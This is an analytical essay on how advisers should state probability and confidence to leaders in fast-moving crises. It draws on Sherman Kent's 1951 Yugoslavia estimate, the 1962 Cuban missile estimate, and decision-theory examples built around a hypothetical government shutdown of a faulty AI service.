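# How experts should state technical uncertainty to political leaders in a fast-moving crisis

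## How a judgment gets lost between expert and leader

Political leaders in a crisis act largely on estimates. An estimate is a judgment about something the adviser doesn't know for certain, either a hidden fact, such as the purpose of a building in an aerial photograph, or a future event, such as an invasion. Intelligence analysts, scientists, technical evaluators and company experts all give such judgments to the elected or appointed officials who must decide. An estimate has to convey both what the adviser thinks and how likely the adviser thinks it is, but the likelihood often fails to reach the leader. Much of the modern discussion of that failure goes back to a 1951 American estimate about Yugoslavia.

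Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Moscow in 1948, and by early 1951 the Soviet allies bordering the country were arming quickly. On 20 March, the US intelligence agencies issued NIE 29-51, "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951". A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gives the agencies' agreed judgment on a question. Despite its title, this one gave no probability. *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper from that spring, quotes the main conclusion at length. The agencies could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. They gave reasons why it might and might not, and then judged from the military and propaganda preparations that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

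A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the people behind the estimate, what odds those words stood for. Kent answered that he personally had put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower, even though the staff had read the estimate closely.

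Kent, a Yale historian, had joined the CIA in late 1950 as deputy head of its new Office of National Estimates, which he ran from 1952 to 1967. The CIA's director created the office after the agency's previous analytical arm failed to foresee the Korean War, according to Donald Steury's introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). The office's senior panel, the Board of National Estimates, was responsible for every NIE, including one in 1962 that misjudged Soviet plans for missiles in Cuba.

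After the conversation, Kent asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 account of the affair, that this shook him more than the State Department's misreading. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the board had overseen it, and a committee of agency chiefs had approved it. They had all agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely the attack was, so the board had no shared judgment for even a more careful reader at the State Department to recover.

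The CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), a draft dated 20 February, already has the phrase in nearly the same words, so it was not a last-minute compromise. The agencies kept using it after Kent's discovery. On 4 May they published a *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which listed new troop movements, aircraft deliveries and border incidents, and concluded that these gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility of an attack. A reader who had taken the original to mean 20 percent could not have told whether the agencies had raised their estimate to 25 percent or to 75.

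### Facts, secrets and decisions not yet made

The difficulty came partly from what the board had to judge. Kent's essay begins with an officer reporting three things from a photographic reconnaissance flight. The first is that there is a new airfield whose longest runway is 10,000 feet. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the country that owns it, which Kent calls "the Blanks", could easily lengthen the runways and add the field to its system of strategic bases, and that it may, or probably will, do so.

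The airfield's existence is as close as intelligence comes to plain fact, since the camera recorded it. Its purpose is also a fact, and the Blanks know it, but the officer has to infer it from the aircraft on the field, which are all military, and the support area, which resembles those at known military sites. Kent reckoned that such evidence makes the case about 90 percent of the way, and the officer says "almost certainly" to mark the remaining doubt. The Blanks may not have decided whether to lengthen the runway, in which case no one knows the answer. A better photograph or a well-placed agent could settle what the airfield is for, but not a decision that nobody has made. An adviser who must estimate that decision has only the logic of the situation to go on.

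Kent observed that most of what leaders want to know cannot be stated as plain fact, because governments guard most closely what others most want to learn. He could not say whether the Soviets had secretly made a decision about attacking Yugoslavia or had not yet decided. Archives opened since then suggest they had not. In *Stalinism Revisited*, the historian Mark Kramer describes a closed meeting in Moscow in January 1951 at which Stalin ordered his East European allies to expand their armies rapidly. The forces of the four allied states bordering Yugoslavia grew from 346,000 troops in January 1950 to 590,000 two years later. Yet no invasion came, and Kramer concludes that Stalin "never firmly decided" about one either way. The board was right about the preparations, but in March 1951 the Soviets had probably not made a decision that it could have discovered.

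Advisers can seldom decline to give an estimate. Kent complained that, by convention, an estimator could not write that something was impossible to estimate. Officials would ask what he was paid for, or say that they needed the figure for planning, that nobody expected it to be accurate, and that if the experts refused they would have to ask people who knew less. Kent's office usually gave way and added warnings to its answer. Once it had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. Fearing that someone would separate the tables from the warnings, the office printed an order across them in red not to use them without the accompanying text.

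Kent blamed the writers as well as the customers. He thought writers used phrases like "serious possibility" because they seem to convey a definite meaning while sparing the writer responsibility for it. He found the same evasion in "apparently" and "it seems", which leave the reader unable to tell who holds the view or why.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent concluded that the board had been trying to state odds without numbers and had misused the words. He and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a table that tied a handful of phrases to odds, but some people in the office resisted it. Kent called them, unkindly, "poets", and called his own side "mathematicians". According to Kent, the poets believed that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a broad sense, and must accept that readers may take away the wrong message.

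The poets had reasonable arguments. One told Kent that he was no mathematician at all, and that he resembled those sociologists who give language a bogus precision through artificial definitions. The poets thought phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" convey a shade of likelihood that is useful when the evidence could never support "probably". Kent replied that a writer who uses such phrases is quoting odds while pretending not to. R. Jack Smith, one of his chief deputies, complained that all the "2-to-1" and "50-50" was turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". According to Davis (2002), in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, Kent answered, with an expletive, that he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

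Kent had no answer to the argument that there are probably as many poets among the people who read estimates as among those who write them, and that such readers will miss distinctions the writer has worked hard to draw. A writer who aims only at the general idea may then succeed where a precise one fails. Kent accepted this but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." He was right to accept it, because no rule for writers can by itself guarantee what a leader will understand.

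One of Kent's own footnotes adds to the poets' case. If an adviser believes there is a 30 percent chance that something dangerous is true, an adviser using Kent's approved vocabulary would call it "improbable" or "unlikely". A leader would probably hear a much more dismissive judgment than the adviser intended, although a 30 percent chance of something grave is highly significant. Kent saw ways around this that took a few more words. The example is a stronger objection to his vocabulary than to his aim, since "about a 30 percent chance" conveys the adviser's meaning with few extra words.

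The dispute continued after Kent left office. In the 1970s Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do. Marchio's history of the period, *If the Weatherman Can*, takes its title from that remark. In 2002 Davis still counted the choice between bookies and poets among the problems Kent had left to his successors.

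### Probability, confidence and how to keep score

Probability is the adviser's judgment of how likely a statement is to be true, from 0 to 100 percent. Confidence is the adviser's judgment of how sound the basis for that probability is. *ICD 203*, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on analytic standards, calls for analysts to explain both. Under the directive, confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the number and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic.

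An estimate can combine high probability with low confidence, or the reverse. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin puts heads at 50 percent and is fully confident in that figure. An adviser who has one report from a usually reliable agent might put an attack at 80 percent with low confidence, because a second report could change the figure a lot. Everyday phrasing blurs the difference. Kent noticed that writers liked to soften "it is likely" into "we believe it is likely", although his office took "we believe" and "likely" each to mean about 75 percent. Anyone who took both literally would multiply them and get 56 percent. Kent thought "likely" alone should express the odds.

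One outcome can rarely show whether an adviser's probabilities deserve trust. Friedman points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that if a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual remedy is to collect all the cases in which generals said 70 percent and check whether they won about 70 percent of them. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

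If a well-calibrated adviser makes ten forecasts at 90 percent, about nine should come true. If only six do, the record suggests overconfidence, which means stating judgments with more certainty than the adviser's track record supports. But a firm verdict needs more than ten forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser would see seven or fewer of the ten come true about 7 percent of the time, assuming the forecasts are unrelated.

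An adviser can also be well calibrated without helping a leader tell dangerous cases from the rest. This happens if one war scare in ten ends in war and the adviser says "10 percent" every time. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the results over many judgments. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. An adviser who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so that figure is a useful benchmark for admitted ignorance.

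Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. An adviser who says 90 percent each time and is right nine times out of ten averages 0.09. One who says 90 percent but is right only six times out of ten averages 0.33, which is worse than admitting ignorance, and would have averaged 0.24 by saying 60 percent each time. When 1951 ended without an invasion, the board member who had meant 20 percent would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the member who had meant 80 percent 0.64. One outcome cannot show which of them judged best, but the sentence they all endorsed gave no number to score, so the agencies could not have measured their own accuracy even with a hundred more like it.

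### What a crisis adds

The Yugoslav estimate was misunderstood under fairly easy conditions. At least a month passed between draft and publication, and a reader happened to ask the right question a few days later. A leader in a crisis may have only hours, and no later conversation that would reveal the misunderstanding. Lack of time also affects the judgment itself. Friedman notes that time pressure and stress push officials from structured analysis toward intuition, which amplifies their biases. The institution Kent built was poorly suited to crises. Steury judged it better at long-run subjects such as military economics than at sudden political shifts or warning of attack.

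Evidence in a crisis can also change by the hour. If an adviser says 30 percent in the morning and 50 percent at noon, the leader knows the direction and size of the change. The leader can't learn both from "serious possibility", even if the adviser adds emphasis. The leader's choice may be hard to reverse, whether it is to act or to wait until it is too late to act. A misreading as large as the one in 1951 could then determine which choice the leader makes.

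Past experience helps advisers and leaders less than it helps weather forecasters, who can check their forecasts every day. Grave international events are rare, officials seldom attach explicit probabilities to them, and governments classify the most important judgments. Adviser and leader may therefore both lack a record that shows how far to trust an estimate of "90 percent" in a crisis.

The leader usually cannot make up for this by checking the reasoning. Anyone can see a runway in Kent's photograph, but only a specialist can say that the buildings beside it look like those of a military base, and the leader has to trust the specialist on how strong the resemblance is. Leaders would be in the same position in an AI emergency, a sudden event that AI systems cause or drive and in which leaders must decide before the facts are clear. Most of the relevant expertise might then be inside the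 companies that built the systems.

How should an adviser state a probability, and the confidence behind it, so that a leader who has little time and cannot check the reasoning understands the adviser's actual judgment?

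## What decision theory says a leader needs to be told

To state a probability usefully, an adviser has to know what the leader will do with it. Decision theory, the study of choice when results are uncertain, offers a simple way to work this out. Each option has an expected loss, found by multiplying the loss from each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

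In an invented example, experts suspect that a widely used AI service has a hidden fault that will do serious damage over the next two days. The government can order the company to shut the service down. A shutdown would do 10 units of harm, on whatever scale the government chooses, because businesses and hospitals would lose the service whether or not the fault is real. If the fault is real and the service keeps running, the fault will do 200 units of harm. A shutdown now would prevent all 200.

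Shutting down costs C for certain. Leaving the service on costs L if the fault is real, which has probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Shutting down therefore has the lower expected cost when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the action threshold, and here it is 10/200, or 5 percent. *The boy who cried wolf* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calls C/L the cost-loss ratio and uses it to work out when a forecaster should issue a warning.

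A threshold this low leads to many unnecessary shutdowns. If the leader orders a shutdown every time well-calibrated advisers put the chance of a fault at 6 percent, about 94 out of 100 shutdowns will be unnecessary. The policy is still right, since the 100 shutdowns cost 1,000 and the six real faults would have cost 1,200, but a leader may lose patience with it. Roulston and Smith allow for this with a compliance rate, the share of warnings that people act on. At a probability of 20 percent, the expected cost is 10 if the leader always follows the warning and 25 if the leader follows only half of such warnings.

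Medicine has used the idea behind this calculation for decades. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, by Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, describes an approach by Pauker and Kassirer in which the treatment threshold is worked out beforehand and the physician only has to judge a probability. In a crisis, the adviser has to supply the probability, while C and L depend partly on what the leader values. An adviser who says only "shut it down" has decided for the leader how much a day without the service matters to the country.

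Ranking the options isn't enough either. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that the best chance of success may still be too small to justify sending them, and that McChrystal's report did not address this. In the invented case, a shutdown offers the best chance of avoiding the damage whether p is 1 percent or 90 percent.

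### Acting now or waiting a day

Leaders can often wait for more evidence. Suppose one more day of investigation would show for certain whether the fault is real, but a real fault would do half its damage in the meantime. If the fault is real, the country suffers 100 in damage and then pays 10 for a shutdown that prevents the rest, a total of 110. If the fault isn't real, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 110p, where p is the probability that the fault is real. Shutting down now still costs 10, so it is the best choice only when p is above 10/110, or about 9 percent.

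| Chance that the fault is real | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of shutting down now | Expected cost of waiting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 7% | 14 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 22 |

If the probability of harm is 7 percent, a leader should order a shutdown when the only alternative is to do nothing, but should wait if it is possible to wait a day. If only a tenth of the damage happened on the first day, waiting would cost 30p and the threshold for acting at once would rise to 33 percent. So the leader needs to know how likely the harm is, how fast it would build up, and when better evidence would arrive.

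Real crises last more than two days, and the evidence seldom settles everything, but a rule of the same form holds in at least one more complicated problem. *Wait and See* (Tan, 2026) studies an owner who must decide at each of many stages whether to pay for prevention or wait, while the risk of failure rises unpredictably. The owner does best by paying for prevention once the probability of failure passes a critical level.

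### What "unlikely" leaves out

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an NIE on Iran's nuclear program, includes a note defining "unlikely" and "remote" as a less than even chance. All three probabilities in the table are less than even, so an adviser could call the fault "unlikely" at 2 percent, when a shutdown would be a waste, and at 20 percent, when even a day's delay would be a serious mistake. A leader who read the word as the note defines it still couldn't tell whether the adviser's estimate was above or below either threshold.

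A narrower phrase may not help. Kent defined "almost certainly not" as a probability of about 7 percent, give or take 5, and that range of 2 to 12 percent also includes both thresholds.

The council's note reserves phrases such as "we cannot rule out" for unlikely or remote events that deserve mention because of their consequences. The estimate says that the agencies cannot rule out that Iran has acquired a nuclear weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad. A leader can infer from the phrase that L is large and p is below 50 percent. But when L is large, the action threshold is usually low, so the decision to act may depend on whether p is 1 percent or 15 percent.

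Words are enough when every probability they might mean falls on the same side of the leader's threshold. In the invented case, "likely" would be enough because any probability above 50% calls for an immediate shutdown. An intelligence practitioner made a similar point in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, recalling debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have served the customer. Words are enough for many decisions, but an adviser who doesn't know the leader's threshold can't be sure they are enough for the present one.

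### What confidence adds to a probability

Advisers are also supposed to report their confidence, but a single label of high, moderate or low can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They base all three on what they call second-order uncertainty, which is the weight an adviser gives to each probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that could be the right one to draw from the evidence. For example, an adviser might estimate a probability of 7 percent while accepting that the right figure could be 3 or 11 percent.

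The reliability of the evidence is how far the judgment rests on facts about this case rather than on the adviser's prior beliefs. A doctor may tell a patient that she is unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or because she has tested negative for it many times. The probability may be the same in both cases, but only the tests give evidence about this patient. In the invented case, advisers might say 7 percent because about that share of similar alarms have proved real, or because engineers have examined this system.

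Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the reliability of evidence affects whether a leader may justly harm others. A shutdown hurts a company and its customers, who may have done nothing wrong, and many people think a government should not cause such harm without concrete evidence. Criminal courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason, even when it might persuade a jury. Their main political example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified as preemption. Preemption requires reliable evidence of an imminent threat, but the intelligence on Iraqi weapons was largely circumstantial, and analysts had interpreted it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behavior. Four years later, Bush decided not to bomb a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, partly because the evidence was weak.

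The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of figures that an adviser thinks informed people could defend. It may be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate simulations are detailed and rigorous, yet different models and data sets give substantially different results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore asks its authors to rate the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts separately.

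A wide range gives the leader a reason to find out why the advisers disagree. If one team puts the chance of a fault at 3 percent and another at 11, waiting is the better choice at the first figure and an immediate shutdown is better at the second. Perhaps one team has seen records that the other hasn't. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that agreement makes a decision more legitimate, and that many observers faulted the Bush administration for going to war without conclusively rebutting the State Department's dissent on Iraq's supposed uranium program. But some disagreements don't affect the choice. The board members who meant anything from 20 to 80 percent in 1951 would all have made the same recommendation about the AI service.

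Responsiveness to new information is how much the adviser expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and resources actually available. It helps the leader decide whether to act now or wait. At 7 percent, waiting is the best choice if tomorrow's investigation will settle the matter. If the investigation will reveal nothing, waiting only lets half the damage happen, and its expected cost is 14, the same as doing nothing. The leader should then shut the service down at once, at a cost of 10. The right order differs between the two situations even though the probability and the evidence behind it are the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser think a drop in responsiveness decided the timing of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, once analysts had run out of ways to learn more.

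In classical decision theory, the other two parts of confidence have no direct role in a choice the leader has to make at once. Suppose an adviser thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2 percent or 12 percent. Leaving the service on would have an expected cost of 4 or 24, which averages 14. A firm estimate of 7 percent gives the same 14. Only the average figure enters the calculation, so the leader should treat the vague 7 percent like the firm one. Many people, however, would rather bet on known odds than on ambiguous ones, even when the average is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Friedman and Zeckhauser say most decision theorists consider it a mistake.

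The decision theorists' arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the losses that someone has included. A leader who thinks it wrong to close a business on thin evidence is applying a moral standard, not miscalculating the odds. To apply that standard, the leader needs to be told how strong the evidence is, separately from the odds.

Some intelligence professionals doubt that probability and confidence can be kept separate in practice. In a 2019 research paper, the National Intelligence University found that the same factors feed into both and that the labels confuse analysts and their readers. It called "almost certainly" with low confidence a nonsensical judgment. Whether it is nonsensical depends on which part of confidence is low. An adviser whose average figure is 95 percent can give at most a one in ten chance that the right figure is 50 percent or below, which leaves little room for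 a wide range of opinion. But an adviser can easily reach 95 percent from general knowledge with almost no evidence about the case. The label "low confidence" doesn't distinguish between these two situations, but a sentence such as "we have almost no direct evidence, and expect none before Friday" does.

### The case against numbers

Many experienced people accept that leaders need some sense of the odds but object to giving them numbers. Mark Lowenthal, author of one of the most influential textbooks on intelligence, warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". US agencies have officially taken the same view. The National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate*, a January 2007 summary of an NIE on Iraq's stability, says that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". On this view, a vague word is the honest way to report a vague judgment.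 The practitioner in The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that demanding exact odds makes judgments less accurate.

A number doesn't have to be exact, though. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gives "75% plus or minus 10%" and "65% to 85%" as alternatives to a single figure. A range shows how imprecise the judgment is, which a word like "unlikely" does not. If the range includes the threshold, the leader will still need a central figure, as in "between 2 and 12 percent, most likely about 7." Gregory Treverton's CIA case study, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, draws a similar conclusion. Low confidence is no reason for an adviser to withhold the probability.

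A deeper objection is that some situations have no usable odds. James Mattis, a general who later became secretary of defense, wrote that it is "not scientifically possible" to predict the outcome of a military action accurately. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, calls people who hold this view agnostics. He replies that if nobody can judge a policy's chances, nobody can say that one policy is more likely to work than another, and most policy debate becomes meaningless. In the invented case, a leader who leaves the service on is acting as if p were below the threshold, even if they decline to discuss the odds.

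This reply shows that every choice implies some view of the odds, but it doesn't show that the adviser's view is any better than a guess. Friedman concedes that the theory can show people how to act consistently on their beliefs but not how to form them. Purdue, reviewing Friedman's book, observed that no calculation can include threats nobody is aware of. An adviser can be right to put the chance of the suspected fault at 7 percent while the real danger is one that nobody has thought to look for. The adviser should still give the estimate and say what it covers.

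Other critics say political judgment involves more than expected value. Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, complained that *War and Chance* leaves out the competition, prior commitments, infighting and personal quirks that shape real policy. In his view, policymaking is "aided, but not determined" by careful assessment of uncertainty. Friedman would accept this, since he holds that assessing probability is necessary but not sufficient for a sound decision.

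Many political considerations can enter the calculation as costs. Suppose the leader expects an unnecessary shutdown to do political damage worth another 20. If the leader can't wait, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, because shutting down now costs 30 when there is no fault and 10 when there is. The leader still needs to know whether the probability of a fault is above that threshold. Fixed rules, such as a legal bar on closing a company without evidence, are harder to include because they limit what the leader may do whatever the odds.

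Some of the resistance to using numbers is more about how people behave than about theory. Friedman describes "rejectionists", who fear that numbers will mislead leaders or expose advisers to unfair blame, and "cynics", who think that officials prefer vagueness because it hides their doubts and protects them when they are wrong. His impression from conversations with hundreds of practitioners was that such self-serving vagueness is uncommon and occurs mainly among pundits and at the highest levels of government. This is only partly reassuring, because officials at those levels make the decisions in a crisis.

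Argument alone can't settle how people respond to numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser turned the worry about false rigor into testable claims. Numbers might make leaders more willing to act, less willing to gather more information, or prone to give an adviser's judgment too much weight in either direction. They might also make the estimate itself worse, if advisers think more naturally in words. Data are also needed to tell whether precise figures carry real information, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) examined in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* using 888,328 forecasts of world events. We can tell without an experiment that "unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of a 5 percent threshold. Experiments can't establish how much evidence a government should have before it harms a company.

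### Options in place of odds

Another proposal is for advisers to stop giving odds and look for options that have tolerable results across many scenarios. It comes from work on "deep uncertainty", in which analysts cannot settle on probabilities for the scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies it to AI. Governments would draw up a broad set of AI crisis scenarios and then favor capabilities that are useful in many of them or that protect cheaply against the worst. They would also agree on warning signs in advance and review their choices when one appeared.

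Climate economists have used formal versions of this approach. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two common rules. Under the max-min rule, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under the min-max regret rule, the decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's result in a scenario and the best result any option could achieve in that scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used the regret rule to rank climate policies drawn from 100 model structures.

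Under both rules, the best choice is to shut down the AI service now. If the fault is real, the loss is 10 from shutting down now, 110 from waiting and 200 from doing nothing. If it isn't, the loss is still 10 from shutting down now and zero from the other options. The worst loss from shutting down now is therefore 10, compared with 110 for waiting and 200 for doing nothing. Its largest regret is also 10, compared with 100 for waiting and 190 for doing nothing.

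But neither rule uses p, so both would give the same result if the chance of a fault were one in a thousand. Over a thousand such alarms, the shutdowns would cost 10,000 and prevent about one fault costing 200. The 2025 survey warns that max-min decisions are often too conservative. In this case the rules work like a worst-case estimate, which describes the most harmful outcome thought possible without giving its probability.

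The answer also depends on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose someone adds a remote scenario in which there is no fault and the shutdown sets off a chain of hospital failures costing 300. An immediate shutdown would then have the worst possible result and the largest regret, so both rules would recommend waiting instead. Whoever draws up the list has to judge which scenarios are probable enough to include, and the leader never sees that judgment.

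Searching for sturdy options is more useful than the rules for choosing among them. Suppose the government could order the company to switch off the service's riskiest functions for a day, at a cost of 1, and that this would cut the first day's damage from 100 to 20. If the fault proved real, the full shutdown would follow. The expected cost is 1 + 30p, which is lower than that of any other option for every probability between about 1 and 30 percent. Advisers who say 3 percent and 11 percent can therefore agree on what to do. The leader still needs to hear that the chance is somewhere in that range. The option exists only if somebody has prepared it beforehand, so planning across many scenarios should take place before a crisis.

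Advisers can also present scenarios and their probabilities together. The CIA's case study of the Iran estimate cites a 1990 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, the only one of its kind that Friedman and Zeckhauser found among 379 declassified NIEs. It used a simple figure to show four scenarios for the following year, each with a few lines of explanation and a rough probability. The most likely scenario came first but got no more space than the others.

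## The Cuban missile crisis: an estimate that was wrong and a crisis run on partial facts

On 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies concluded in SNIE 85-3-62, a Special National Intelligence Estimate (an NIE made at short notice), that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect it, and that Soviet nuclear missile bases on the island would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. The first ballistic missiles had probably landed there during the previous two weeks, according to an internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962). Sherman Kent's office drafted the estimate, eleven years after the Yugoslav affair had shown him the danger of leaving the odds out of an estimate.

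The agencies were trying to explain a sudden flow of Soviet weapons to Cuba and to judge what the Soviets would send next. Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed exile invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and feared another. Between mid-July and early September 1962, about 70 ships brought Soviet arms and construction equipment to the island. On 29 August, a U-2 high-altitude spy plane photographed launch sites for SA-2 antiaircraft missiles in western Cuba.

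### Four conclusions without odds

The estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), begins with five lettered conclusions. In conclusion A, the agencies "believe" that the main purpose of the buildup is to strengthen the Communist regime against an American attempt to overthrow it. They add that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they want to prevent. In conclusion B, the agencies say that the weapons are improving Cuba's air and coastal defenses, and that a more secure Castro would do more to stir up revolution in Latin America.

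In Conclusion C, the agencies wrote that the Soviets "may be tempted" to add weapons that they could call defensive but that had a more offensive character, such as light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles. Conclusion D covers a submarine base and medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach much of the United States. The agencies thought the Soviets could gain "considerable military advantage" from either, and that the base was more likely. But they judged that either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean that Moscow had become far more willing to take risks.

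None of the four gives odds, so a reader learns that missiles are less likely than a submarine base but not how likely either is. The word "chances" appears only in conclusion E, where the agencies judge that the United States has a better chance than before of winning a vote on sanctions in the Organization of American States.

People close to the estimate summed up conclusion D in different words. In a cable that the State Department lists as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, CIA headquarters told its absent director that the draft described missiles as "unlikely". Looking back in 1964, Kent wrote "unlikely" in one passage and "highly unlikely" in another. Lehman wrote "most improbable". In Kent's vocabulary, "unlikely" could describe a 30 percent chance, while "almost certainly not" meant about 7 percent. A president would have reason to prepare quite differently for those two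 chances of nuclear missiles in Cuba.

In the discussion behind the conclusions, the agencies warned that Soviet planners had almost certainly considered putting nuclear weapons in Cuba, so this contingency "must be examined carefully". The warning does not appear in the conclusions, so a leader who read only those would have missed it.

### The director's hunch

John McCone, the CIA's director, thought the missiles were coming. He raised the possibility with senior officials on 10 August and again on 21 August, when the missile units had scarcely left the Soviet Union. On 23 August he went to France for a month on his honeymoon, but he kept arguing his case by cable. The CIA historian McAuliffe later published the cables in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (1992).

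The antiaircraft missiles made McCone suspicious. On 10 September he cabled that he found such "extensive costly defenses" hard to explain and thought it quite possible that they were there to hide something, such as medium-range missiles that would arrive later. He asked Kent's board to study Soviet motives, and Lehman considered the estimate of 19 September to be, in effect, the board's reply. McCone read the estimate's conclusions in France and answered the next day that a missile base would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position elsewhere, and that they might take unexpected risks to get it.

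He was right about the missiles, but his cables were no more precise than the estimate. He wrote of a "hunch" and of what the Soviets "might" do. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), writes that he always seemed to find signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. One success can't show that his judgment was generally better than Kent's. Still, the head of US intelligence thought the danger was much greater than his agencies did, and nobody could have learned this from the estimate, which contains no dissent.

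Zegart attributes the omission to the rules of the process. Agencies used dissenting footnotes to argue about evidence, while McCone "had a hypothesis in search of evidence". James Wirtz, another scholar, credits McCone with not forcing his opinion on the analysts. If the estimate had used numbers, one sentence could have given the board's figure and McCone's higher one, putting his view on record without changing the analysts' judgment.

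The photographs that confirmed there were missiles in Cuba came late. One U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and China had brought down another, so on 10 September nervous officials split a plan for two long flights over Cuba into four short ones that avoided the SA-2 sites. Clouds then delayed the flights. Observers in Cuba saw a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects on 12 September and another heading toward San Cristóbal, in the west, on 17 September. Their reports reached CIA analysts on 21 and 27 September. By about 1 October the analysts had connected the reports and asked for photographs of the area. The committee that approved flights agreed on 9 October, and the plane flew on 14 October. Photo-interpreters identified a medium-range missile site the next day, and Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October.

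### Kent's defense

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) conceded that "we came down on the wrong side". But he argued that no method of estimating could come close to certainty about what a foreign government would do in such a situation, and that similar evidence would lead to similar mistakes in the future.

He began with the lack of direct evidence. In the six months before 14 October, the agencies had collected more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", but none of those had arrived by 19 September. But the president's intelligence advisory board, with the benefit of hindsight, listed 35 indications of the Soviet deployment.

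The analysts had good reason to distrust such reports. Lehman found 211 reports in CIA files that claimed missile activity in Cuba before January 1962, and every one was false or a misunderstanding. Refugees had reported missiles on the island before the Soviets had sent any weapons.

Without direct evidence, Kent's staff relied on the pattern of Soviet behavior. The Soviets had been cautious in earlier crises, and the staff reasoned that they must have known how furious Americans were about a Communist Cuba. The staff therefore concluded that the Soviets would not take such a risk "in Cuba of all places".

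Kent also described two temptations that his office had resisted. One was to avoid making an estimate by writing only that the Soviets might do this or that. He thought this was safe for the author but useless to anyone who had to plan. The other was to write a worst-case estimate, which would have listed every harmful thing the Soviets could do. Nobody could accuse its author of complacency, but Kent expected that leaders would either tire of hearing "wolf" and ignore a real warning, or take fright and make a drastically wrong decision.

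His objections to both are sound, but the agencies could instead have kept their main judgment, that the buildup was defensive, and added the chance that they were wrong and the signs that would show it. A sentence such as "we think there is about a 10 percent chance that the Soviets will install ballistic missiles this year" would have given an estimate without crying wolf. Kent defended the Cuban estimate in the same year that he wrote his essay on the Yugoslav one, yet in that defense he did not consider whether odds would have improved the Cuban estimate.

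### What the critics found

In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reassessment published in the CIA's own journal, Smith (2007) clears Kent's staff of several common charges. He finds that they asked the right question and considered the right answer before rejecting it. Their mistake, in his view, was failing to test an important assumption, that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Smith suggests that deliberately checking it might have led Washington to explain its feelings to the Soviets directly, or at least led the analysts to qualify their prediction.

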